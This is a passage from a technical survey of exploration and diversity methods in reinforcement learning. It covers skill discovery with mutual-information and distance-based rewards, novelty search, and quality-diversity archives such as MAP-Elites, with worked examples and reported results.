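Like IPS-GRPO, counting answers works only where outcomes are easy to label. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead calculates a bonus from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In these experiments, training with the bonus eliminated the usual drop in pass@k below the base model at large $k$. That is a stronger result than Song and colleagues obtained, and the method does not need labelled outcomes. But its measure of novelty is harder to inspect because it depends on what the model represents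 internally.

### Coverage without a repertoire

An agent can visit every room of a game and still be able to do very little on request. Coverage measures where the agent has been during training, whereas a repertoire consists of the behaviours it can still produce. A bonus such as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits, rewards coverage but gives the agent less and less reason to maintain its repertoire. After 10,000 visits, the bonus for a room is a hundredth of the bonus for a new one, so if the room offers no task reward, the agent gains almost nothing by remembering how to reach it. All its behaviour depends on the same network parameters, so each update that helps it reach a new room can damage what it learned about an old one.

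In language models too, variety over time differs from variety at any one moment. Song and colleagues point out that a model could maximise a bonus based on historical counts by filling each group with eight copies of whichever answer it has given least often. It would cover many answers over time but give only one in each group. A model trained with Batch could instead give the same eight different answers every time and never discover any others.

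States also describe behaviour poorly. A robot that hops across a room and one that crawls pass through the same positions on the floor, so counting positions does not distinguish them. Go-Explore's archive prevents the agent from forgetting places, but it has the same limitation because it keeps only one route to each cell. In the robot experiment, the robot threw the object onto the shelf in some stored routes and set it down gently in others. The archive preserved these differences by storing the routes separately. A single policy can preserve them only if it has an input that specifies which behaviour to produce, and if training continues to reward each behaviour after it is no longer new.

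## Learning distinct skills without a task reward

A *skill-conditioned* policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, has an input $z$ that selects its behaviour, where $z$ is a label or a short vector of numbers. During training, the algorithm usually draws $z$ at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.

An untrained policy behaves much the same whatever the label, so the reward has to make its behaviour depend on the label. The most common approach is to reward the agent when its behaviour reveals which label it has. This needs no task, and unlike a novelty bonus, the reward for an easily recognised skill need not shrink as the agent repeats it.

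### The reward for being recognisable

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned this idea into a widely used method, DIAYN. It starts from *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the states $S$ that the agent visits and the label $Z$, it is

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big].$$

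Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the label before anyone sees the agent, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the entropy that remains after seeing one state. The probability $p(z \mid s)$ is hard to compute, because it depends on how often every skill visits every state. DIAYN therefore trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to estimate it. On average, the logarithm of the estimate $q(z \mid s)$ cannot exceed that of the true probability, so substituting it gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The quantity inside the average then becomes the agent's reward at each step:

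$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

With four equally likely skills, $p(z) = 0.25$ and the reward depends on the discriminator's estimate as follows.

| Probability given to the correct skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1.00 (certain) | log 4 = 1.39 |

The term $-\log p(z)$ is the same for every skill here, but without it the reward could never be positive. An agent able to end the episode early, for example by falling over, would then do so as soon as possible.

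One round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a label, with equal probability for each, and keep it for the episode.
2. Run the policy with that label and record the states it visits.
3. Compute the reward for each state from the discriminator's estimate.
4. Update the policy to collect more of this reward, with a bonus for random actions.
5. Train the discriminator to identify the label from the recorded states.

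Suppose four skills move a point around a room, and skill 2 drifts slightly left by chance. The discriminator's estimated probability for skill 2 on that side rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so skill 2 now receives a reward of 0.18 for going there. The estimates for the other three skills fall to about 0.23, so they receive −0.07 there. Skill 2 then moves further left and the others move away, which makes the skills easier for the discriminator to tell apart. Both networks benefit from the same change, so training is more stable than in methods where two networks compete.

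DIAYN keeps the skill labels equally likely throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, instead learned how often to use each label. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested learning these frequencies, the more distinct skills were chosen more often and so received more training, and the effective number of skills fell by a factor of about ten.

### What the simulated walkers learned

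Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on three simulated bodies without a task reward. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

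Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard task of moving forwards, while algorithms trained on that task typically score 1,000 to 3,000. But a hopper can reach 1,000 just by standing for the whole episode, so the score alone is weak evidence of hopping. No ant skill both ran directly forwards and scored above 1,000, which is about the score an untrained ant gets by doing nothing.

The skills were more useful as building blocks. In one test, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order and earned a reward only when it reached one. A second policy chose which skill to run for the next 100 steps. This combination outperformed two standard algorithms that controlled the joints directly, as well as a method with an exploration bonus. It did even better when the discriminator was given only the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they took the ant. Limiting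 the discriminator's input in this way uses human knowledge of the task, much as a hand-chosen behaviour descriptor does.

### Why the skills may go nowhere

With four skills, the reward cannot exceed $\log 4$, and a very small difference between the skills can be enough to reach this maximum. Suppose a robot stands still and holds one knee at a slightly different angle for each skill. If the discriminator can reliably distinguish these angles, the robot receives the maximum reward at every step. Skills that walk 100 metres in different directions receive no more once they are apart, and they receive less at the start, when the discriminator cannot yet distinguish them. The reward therefore gives the agent no incentive to travel.

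Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that two skills can be told apart even if the states they visit differ only slightly. To separate skills further, they used the bonus for random actions. Random actions blur skills that are too close together, which pushes them apart, but only far enough to be distinguished despite the noise. In a test with a moving point, a larger bonus made the skills cover more of the space, but too large a bonus made them hard to tell apart.

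DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills), a related method from 2019, applies mutual information to the change from one state to the next, so it favours skills whose effects a learned model can predict. These skills are easier to plan with, but the objective still has no term for how far apart their results are.

### How many tasks the skills can serve

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that, in environments with finitely many states, even perfectly maximising mutual information would miss some policies. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. Mutual information is then the average KL divergence between each skill's shares and the average shares over all skills. At the optimum, every skill in use is equally far from that average, and any policy closer to it gets a probability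 of zero.

Suppose an environment has three rooms and the agent can choose among three policies or mixtures of them.

| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Divergence from the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.04 |

Policy C is the best available for a task that rewards time in room 3. But giving it any probability would lower the mutual information, so the optimal set contains only A and B.

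Under a regularity condition, the objective yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states, and adding more labels only produces duplicates. Up to $|A|^{|S|}$ policies might be optimal for some task, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With four actions and ten states, that is up to about a million policies, compared with at most ten skills.

Every skill the objective finds is optimal for some reward that depends on the state, so none is useless in principle. The theorem also shows that the average of the skills is the best starting point for learning a task chosen by an adversary. This second result assumes that the agent can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, which practical algorithms cannot do. A robot has so many possible states that the limit on the number of skills rarely matters in practice. The more serious problem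 is that the objective misses useful policies near the average.

### Rewarding distance

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaced mutual information with a measure based on *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It doesn't use ordinary distance between observations because two camera images can differ in almost every pixel when the robot has barely moved.

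An encoder $\phi$ maps each state to a point in a space with few dimensions, and each skill $z$ is a direction in that space. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z, \qquad \text{where } \|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \le 1 \text{ for states one step apart.}$$

The rewards in an episode add up to $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^\top z$, the net distance moved in $\phi$ along the skill direction $z$. If $z$ has length 1 and a robot can raise its leg in 10 steps, the two poses can be at most 10 apart in $\phi$, so raising the leg earns at most 10. Lowering it again cancels the gain. A place 200 steps away can be up to 200 from the start, so going there can earn up to 200.

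METRA trains the encoder and the policy together. The encoder has only a few dimensions, so it has to use them to represent the parts of the state space that take longest to cross. For a four-legged robot, this favours position on the floor over the many possible leg poses. Park and colleagues argue that agents trained with exploration bonuses can get stuck trying new joint angles without going anywhere. In their experiments, such methods failed to cover even the 29-dimensional state space of the simulated ant.

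METRA was the first method to discover diverse ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid from camera images without a task reward. Across five environments, the agent used METRA's learned space to tackle new tasks without further training, and did better than agents trained with earlier methods.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, showed that the same skill label $z$ can produce different paths at different stages of training. METRA reuses old episodes with their original labels, so it trains on labels that no longer match the behaviour. When they moved the robot's starting point after training, the same skill also followed a different path, because the policy had learned to depend on absolute position. Their method, GenDa, relabels each old episode based on its direction in the current space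 and discourages the policy from using absolute position. It had the best coverage in all their environments and learned meaningful skills for a simulated dog and fish, where the other methods failed.

METRA also has to learn walking north and walking east separately, even though they are the same movement turned by 90 degrees. In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) build this symmetry into the encoder and reward. They prove that the restriction loses nothing when the environment is symmetric, and they report broader coverage and faster learning of later tasks than a strong distance-based method. The proof would not apply to a robot on a slope, where walking uphill differs from walking downhill.

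### Structure from outside

These improvements help a robot travel, but they do not ensure that its movements are useful. The problem grows with the number of joints, because coordinated movements such as walking make up a tiny fraction of the ways a complex body can move. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, tested DIAYN and METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions. DIAYN produced no meaningful behaviour, and METRA moved the arms, legs, torso and head independently and at random.

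METRA also has difficulty learning to walk if the robot observes only its own body. After a full stride, the robot returns to its starting pose, so $\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$ and the total reward are both zero. If the observations also include the robot's position, position dominates the learned space.

Rho and colleagues therefore returned to DIAYN's reward and combined it with 20 recordings of human movement. Before the robot moves, their method trains an encoder to map every pose in one recording to the same direction and different recordings to different directions, then uses this encoder as the discriminator. When $z$ is the direction of the walking recording, the reward is highest in states that resemble walking, so a reward designed to distinguish skills also rewards imitation. Directions between those of the recordings produce variations on the recorded movements.

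The humanoid learned to walk, run, sidestep, move backwards and punch. The recordings contained only one sidestep, to the right, but the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts. When it had to reach goals while moving backwards, it made long detours so that it could keep moving that way. With an imitation method called CALM, the humanoid eventually ran forwards instead. The disadvantage is that learning requires suitable recordings, and the new skills remain variations on them.

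Human judgement can also guide the search without demonstrations. In Luan, Mu and colleagues' *COLLIE* (2026), a person labels short clips of the robot's behaviour as bad, neutral or good, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. The method estimates a score for each new state from its distance to the nearest labelled state of each kind in METRA's learned space, and multiplies METRA's reward by that score. For example, a state at distance 3 from the nearest bad state, 2 from the nearest neutral one and 1 from the nearest good one scores about 1.6, so moving from it earns more than moving from a neutral state. With only a small number of labels, the robot learned skills that stayed diverse but avoided hazardous areas.

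In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method in which a language model puts states into words and the skills must differ in meaning. They consider this impractical for complex bodies because the language model would have to describe too many states. Their own method, GGSD, uses competitive games.

### Skills learned by competing

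GGSD has two policies. Every ten steps, a high-level policy sees the whole game and picks one of five or six skills. A low-level policy then moves the joints, but it sees only its own body and the skill label. The high-level policy earns only the game reward, along with a bonus for using a variety of skills. The low-level policy earns

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \lambda \log q(z \mid s),$$

where the discriminator $q$ also sees only the player's own body and $\lambda$ is between 0.005 and 0.05. Since neither the low-level policy nor the discriminator can see the opponent, a skill cannot become recognisable merely because the opponent is standing somewhere else.

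The researchers trained players for four games, in which ants push each other out of an arena, ants try to touch each other's bodies with a front leg, robot arms play air hockey, and humanoids box. Each player faced earlier versions of itself. After 70,000 updates, the final version won or drew more than half its games against every stored version. Four people played five games each against the pushing ant and won two of the 20.

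Most of the skills were easy to recognise. The ant learned to turn, crawl and push, and the humanoid learned to walk, punch and guard. Switching from one skill to another also produced new movements. Each air-hockey skill on its own moved the arm to one part of the table and held it there, but switching between them made the arm strike the puck. One switch made the boxer lean back to avoid a punch, and the reverse switch made it throw a strong punch forwards.

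To compare GGSD with DIAYN, DADS and METRA, the researchers had an AI model describe a video of each skill and measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning. Any pair that included a skill without a clear meaning scored zero. Over three training runs per method, GGSD scored about twice as high as the best of the other methods for the ant and humanoid, and 28% higher for the robot arm. The measure favours GGSD because the other methods had no information about which movements might be useful. METRA normally uses a continuous range of skills, but the test sampled only five.

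A second test replaced the high-level policy with a person at a keyboard. Five people, including two of the paper's authors, practised for at most five minutes and then made five attempts at each of three tasks that were not part of the training and ran in a different physics simulator. They succeeded at least 84% of the time on every task. On average, they took 83 seconds to guide the ant through a maze, 62 seconds to make it push a cube, and 22 seconds to guide the humanoid through a maze. This is good evidence that people can reuse the skills, though the group was small and nobody tried the same tasks with skills learned by another method.

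Rho and colleagues call game rules a lightweight form of guidance that takes only a few lines of code. But the boxing game needed more than a rule for winning, and its reward had eleven components, including rewards for facing and approaching the opponent and penalties for straining the joints. The game also limits what the player can learn. Boxing, for example, is unlikely to teach a robot to handle small objects.

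They explain the results by the different roles of the two rewards. The game reward determines which behaviours are worth learning, and the mutual-information reward assigns them to different labels. The same explanation fits the humanoid trained on recordings, where the recordings supplied the behaviours. It also explains why DIAYN works on a simple body, where random exploration soon finds recognisable movements, but fails on a complex one.

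### Skills in language models

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, apply the objective to language models. Each prompt begins with a strategy number from 1 to 5, and training combines GRPO's reward for correct answers with a reward for making the answer depend on that number. For strategy $z$, question $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{MI}} = \sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'} p(y_t \mid x, z', y_{<t})}.$$

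Each term is positive when the chosen strategy makes the next token more likely than the five strategies do on average. No discriminator is needed because the model can calculate all five probabilities itself.

Shah and colleagues treat this sum as an estimate of mutual information, but it is generally an overestimate. The denominator gives all five strategies equal weight at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed which one is in use. If each strategy produced two tokens that no other strategy produced, the sum would be $2\log 5$, or 3.2, while the mutual information cannot exceed $\log 5$, or 1.6. The model can therefore keep raising this reward by wording its answers differently for each strategy, whether or not the reasoning changes.

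Learning different strategies can help when a user makes several attempts. If a model solves a problem half the time, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.75. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, the average is still half, but trying each once gives a 0.91 probability of at least one success. If the strategies differ only in wording and both succeed half the time, the probability remains 0.75. Shah and colleagues prove that more mutual information guarantees a larger gain in pass@k, but they assume that any change in the answers also changes the success rate, which excludes strategies that differ only in wording.

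The first experiment used a small model that had to write an arithmetic expression from three digits. With GRPO alone, pass@1 and pass@5 were both 0.793, so extra attempts did not help. With UpSkill, pass@5 rose to 0.897 because different strategies specialised in different operations, but pass@1 fell to 0.390. With a stronger starting model and a KL penalty, UpSkill's extra reward made the results slightly worse.

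The second experiment trained three larger models on 2,000 school-level word problems from GSM8K and tested them on 500 others. The table shows the change in pass@k from the untrained model.

| Model | Correctness reward only | With the strategy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | +5.2% | −9.8% |

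Qwen also improved by 5.2% with the strategy reward alone, without correct answers to learn from. Unlike in the arithmetic test, the larger gains for Qwen and Llama did not reduce pass@1. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model can change its reasoning in a word problem and still reach the same answer, whereas changing one token of a short expression usually makes it wrong.

The results for Qwen and Llama include only runs in which correctness improved and the strategy reward rose clearly above zero, so they do not show how often training fails. Using more than five strategies brought no significant benefit. The skills did not transfer well to the programming test HumanEval, where models trained with the strategy reward generally did no better than those trained without it, and Llama did substantially worse than before training.

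## Novelty search and archives of diverse solutions

An archive stores each behaviour as a separate policy, so improving one cannot damage another, as can happen with a single skill-conditioned policy. The search can then collect thousands of behaviours without losing earlier ones and return to any of them as a starting point, as Go-Explore does with places in a game. Most archive methods come from evolutionary computation, and they work for anything a program can alter and test, including other programs.

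### Novelty search step by step

Novelty search compares policies by their behaviour descriptors. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor can be the two coordinates of the place where it stops. Lehman and Stanley define the novelty of a policy $x$ as its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest behaviour in the archive or the current population. The algorithm repeats four steps:

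1. Run each policy in the population and record its descriptor.
2. Compute each policy's novelty.
3. Add a policy to the permanent archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Let the most novel policies reproduce, with random changes to their networks.

Suppose $k = 2$ and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is 0.5 metres from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. A robot that stops at 7 metres is 4 and 5 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 4.5. This second robot will reproduce even if the goal is at the other end of the corridor. Once several robots have stopped near 7 metres, a new robot that stops there will have low novelty.

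An exploration bonus rewards an agent for each unfamiliar state it visits, whereas novelty search gives a policy one score for its whole run. The search stops when a robot reaches the goal, but reaching the goal does not affect the score.

### The deceptive mazes

Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two mazes, using a simulated robot with distance sensors and a compass that pointed towards the goal. Its controller was a small neural network that gained neurons and connections through mutation. They compared selecting policies for novelty, for closeness to the goal at the end of the run, and by a random score. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the hard maze a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. The table shows how many runs found a successful robot.

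| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search was also faster in the medium maze, averaging about 18,000 evaluations, compared with 56,000 for objective-based search.

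These mazes were designed to be deceptive, so the results are weak evidence of how often novelty search would do better on other problems. A second experiment used an ordinary problem, getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for walkers selected for distance. The single best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with selection for distance. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Selecting for distance can favour falling forwards, which covers some distance immediately, over early attempts at a regular stride, which usually end in a fall.

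### Too many ways to be new

Novelty search did badly in a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed. A robot could wander into the empty space outside, where every slightly different direction led to a new stopping place, so it could be rewarded for novelty indefinitely without learning to steer around a wall. Mouret and Clune (2015) argue more generally in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search does not work well in very large behaviour spaces.

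The number of values in the descriptor is a poor guide to when this happens. Lehman and Stanley also described each robot by 200 positions along its route (400 numbers), and novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. They attribute this to the networks starting small, which led the search to try simple behaviours before complicated ones. Novelty search did worse in the open maze because useless variations were easy to produce and counted as new.

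Novelty search also does not reward improving a behaviour it has already found, so researchers added a measure of quality. But if all policies compete on one quality scale, the search concentrates on the kind of behaviour that scores best. According to Mouret and Clune, Lehman and Stanley likened this in 2011 to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed. Lehman and Stanley instead used *local competition*, which compares each candidate's quality only with that of its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. In a single run, it produced virtual creatures with many different bodies and ways of walking.

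*Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes the aim of quality diversity methods as finding the best possible solution in every region of the behaviour space, with all regions equally important. The fastest crawl found is therefore worth keeping, even though every run is faster.

### MAP-Elites by hand

MAP-Elites, the most widely used quality-diversity algorithm, divides the behaviour space into a grid and keeps the best solution found in each cell, called an *elite*. Mouret and Clune describe it as follows:

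1. Create some random solutions, measure each one's quality and descriptor, and put it in the matching cell.
2. Choose an elite at random and make a mutated copy.
3. Measure the copy's quality and descriptor.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it is better than the current elite, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the solutions are gaits for a two-legged robot, and quality is the distance it walks in metres. The descriptor is the share of time each foot spends on the ground. Dividing both shares into low, middle and high thirds gives a 3 × 3 grid. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain a solution, and the *QD-score* is the total quality of all the elites:

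$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{\text{filled cells } c} f(\text{elite in } c).$$

| New gait | Left and right foot on ground | Distance | Result | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, random | 80%, 90% | 2 | Fills high–high | 1/9 | 2 |
| B, random | 50%, 90% | 3 | Fills middle–high | 2/9 | 5 |
| C, copied from A | 70%, 80% | 4 | Replaces A | 2/9 | 7 |
| D, copied from B | 20%, 80% | 1 | Fills low–high | 3/9 | 8 |
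| E, copied from C | 60%, 80% | 2 | Discarded, since B is better | 3/9 | 8 |
| F, copied from D | 10%, 50% | 6 | Fills low–middle | 4/9 | 14 |
| G, copied from F | 40%, 90% | 5 | Replaces B | 4/9 | 16 |

The best gait, F, descends from D, the worst. A search that kept only the two best gaits would have discarded D and missed this route to F. Work on one kind of behaviour can also help another, as when G improved the middle–high cell although its parent came from a different cell.

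The rule can still discard useful stepping stones. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith, 2026) points out that a solution may be worse than its cell's elite but a better starting point for new behaviours. E might have been such a solution.

The QD-score depends on where zero lies on the quality scale. An archive with one gait that travels 10 metres scores 10, and an archive with three gaits that travel 3 metres each scores 9. If the designer adds 1 to every quality, the scores become 11 and 12, which reverses the ranking. Designers often make such shifts because filling a cell with a solution of negative quality would otherwise lower the score. Coverage can be hard to interpret because some cells may be physically impossible to fill, and nobody may know which.

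Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with novelty search plus local competition, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and random sampling. The task was to evolve neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with the networks' modularity and total wiring cost as descriptors. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for that. The family trees of four elites passed through many distant parts of the grid, which supports the stepping-stone explanation. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary.

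### A robot that recovers from damage

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used such an archive to help a damaged six-legged robot walk. The descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, so six legs give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. Before the robot was used, a variant of MAP-Elites tested millions of gaits in simulation and filled about 13,000 cells.

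When the robot's speed drops, it does not need to diagnose the fault. It searches the archive by trial and error:

1. Try a gait that the archive predicts will be fast, and measure its actual speed.
2. Correct the prediction for that gait and for gaits with similar descriptors.
3. Choose another gait, favouring those with high or uncertain predictions.
4. Stop when a tested gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

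If a gait that relies on a broken leg fails, the predicted speeds of similar gaits also fall, so one test can rule out many gaits at once. In the researchers' illustrated example, the robot had lost a middle leg and ended up with one of the gaits that used that leg least. The table compares the median speeds, in metres per second, with those of a standard gait designed by hand.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait chosen from the archive |
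|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The damaged robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find a gait that worked. The researchers repeated each condition 40 times on the physical robot, using eight separately generated archives, so the result does not depend on one particular archive. When they applied the same kind of trial and error directly to the 36 numbers that define a gait, they found none that worked. The archive made the search possible by reducing it to six meaningful dimensions and leaving out most of the bad gaits.

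This is the clearest practical argument for keeping solutions that are not the best. The gaits that worked for the damaged robot were of little use to the intact one, and a search for the fastest gait would have discarded them. But the method needs a simulator good enough to fill the archive, and the archive must contain a gait that avoids the damaged part.

### Policy gradients in place of random mutation

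A gait with 36 parameters is small enough for random mutation to improve, but a neural-network policy may have tens of thousands of weights. A random step in $D$ dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ of its length in the direction in which quality rises fastest, or about 17% with 36 parameters and 0.7% with 20,000. The rest of the step changes the network in other ways, many of which can spoil the coordination it already has.

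Better mutations help to some extent. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that elites with very different behaviours have much in common and occupy a small part of the parameter space. A mutation can therefore follow the difference between two elites, $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$x' = x_i + \sigma_1 \epsilon + \sigma_2\, (x_j - x_i)\, \eta,$$

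where $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are random and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ set the size of the changes. If both parents have the same value for a weight, only the first, small kind of noise alters it. In 20 runs on a simulated walker, Hutchinson and colleagues found that this raised the average QD-score from 660,000 to 820,000. Copying whole blocks of weights from the second parent as well raised it to 908,000. On a one-legged hopper, the same changes together gained only 5%.

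Reinforcement learning can replace the random step with a deliberate one. PGA-MAP-Elites, which Nilsson and Cully introduced in 2021, trains a *critic*, a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The critic learns from the experience of all the policies the search has tested. Half of the new policies come from random mutation and the other half from gradient steps that raise the critic's estimate,

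$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s, \pi_\theta(s))\big],$$

where $\eta$ is now the step size and $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the action the policy chooses. The archive then decides as usual whether to keep the result.

This gradient does not depend on the cell a policy came from, so it may turn a slow hop into a slightly worse version of the fastest run already in the archive. Later methods therefore give the critic a target descriptor $d$ as another input, so that $Q(s,a,d)$ reflects both the return and how well the behaviour matches the target. The gradient can then improve a hop while keeping it a hop. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of these methods also train a policy that takes the target descriptor as input, and use it to generate candidates for particular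 cells. Such a policy is skill-conditioned, but the designer has chosen what its labels mean. The paper's own method gives each archived policy its own critic and its own pattern of active connections.

A critic learns from rewards, so it fails where rewards are very rare. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) found that PGA-MAP-Elites did well on simulated walkers but had almost no success at guiding an ant through a maze or moving a cube with a robot arm.

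### Searching inside a pretrained model

Bendib and colleagues freeze a *behavioural foundation model* and run MAP-Elites on its input vector $z$ instead of on policy weights. The model is a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ trained in advance on a large set of recorded behaviour without rewards, and changing $z$ changes what it does. Each archive cell therefore holds 50 numbers instead of about 20,000 weights. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

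The comparison covered 18 tasks, with 200,000 evaluations per run and a 50 × 50 grid. On the walkers, the new method was only modestly better than searching the weights, though it was faster. On the ant maze and the cube, every method that searched the weights had a QD-score close to zero, while the new method filled much of the grid with good policies. Even without search, 10,000 random values of $z$ covered more of the grid than 10,000 random networks.

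The smaller number of dimensions does not by itself explain the gain. A method that compressed the archive's own policies into a small space failed on the hard tasks, and so did one that started from policies pretrained on the same data. Nearby values of $z$ produce similar behaviour, and a value halfway between two others usually produces intermediate behaviour, whereas averaging the weights of two ordinary networks often produces a useless policy.

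The model can also replace the critic. A formula uses the rewards seen so far to estimate the vector $z^*$ that should earn the most reward, and the algorithm moves each parent 2% of the way towards it. This worked as well as policy gradients in the same space. Steps much larger than 10% pulled all the policies towards a single behaviour.

The archive can contain only what the frozen model can already do, which limits open-endedness. Data from random exploration produced better models for this purpose than data from experts, because it covered more behaviours. Data from an earlier quality-diversity search was worse than data from random network distillation, apparently because that search had mostly refined what it had already found. Bendib and colleagues suggest continuing to train the model during the search, but have not tested this.

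### Archives without a grid

A grid becomes impractical as the behaviour descriptor gains dimensions. With ten divisions per dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells and seven give ten million. Designers can fix the total number of cells, but each cell then covers a huge range of behaviours, and a small mutation rarely moves a solution from one cell to another.

*Dominated novelty search*, introduced in 2025, does not use cells. It scores each solution by its average distance from the three nearest solutions that are at least as good, and keeps the highest scorers up to a fixed number. Suppose solutions A, B and C have qualities 10, 9 and 3 and descriptors 0, 0.1 and 5. No other solution is as good as A, so A gets an infinite score. Only A is better than B, and it is 0.1 away, so B scores 0.1. A and B are both better than C and are 5 and 4.9 away from it, so C scores 4.95. If there is room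 for two, the archive keeps A and C and drops B, which is similar to A but worse.

Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, tested changes to this rule on a simulated arm, an ant and a walker. Adding a reward for distance from a record of earlier solutions lowered the QD-score on all three tasks, by 21% to 39% when that reward had its highest weight. On the arm, the constant added to each solution's quality made the QD-score practically equivalent to coverage, so the drop there shows only that the archive held fewer behaviours.

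They also changed how parents are chosen, which is random in both MAP-Elites and dominated novelty search. On the ant task, a moderate preference for high-quality parents made no difference, but a strong preference reduced the QD-score by 64% in an archive of 4,096 policies. Coverage fell from almost 100% to 52%, while the quality of the best policy hardly changed.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, replace cells with a smooth measure. Each solution $n$, with quality $f_n$ and descriptor $b_n$, lights up the behaviour space around it, and the brightness at a point $b$ comes from the solution that contributes most there:

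$$v(b) = \max_n f_n \exp\!\big(-\|b - b_n\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big).$$

The soft QD-score is the total of $v(b)$ over the whole space. With one descriptor and $\sigma = 1$, a single solution of quality 1 contributes about 2.5. A second solution of quality 0.5 adds nothing if it behaves identically to the first, and about 1.25 if its behaviour is very different. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, apart from a constant factor.

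The SQUAD algorithm raises a lower bound on this score by following the bound's gradient. The bound has the same form as the objective behind RePPO, with a reward for quality and a penalty for pairs of similar solutions. The best grid-based methods did slightly better than SQUAD with four descriptors, but SQUAD did best with 16. In a task of generating varied portraits of one actor, SQUAD's QD-score was 13,410, compared with 8,700 for the next best method. On a harder task with seven descriptors, the corresponding scores were 2,550 and 390.

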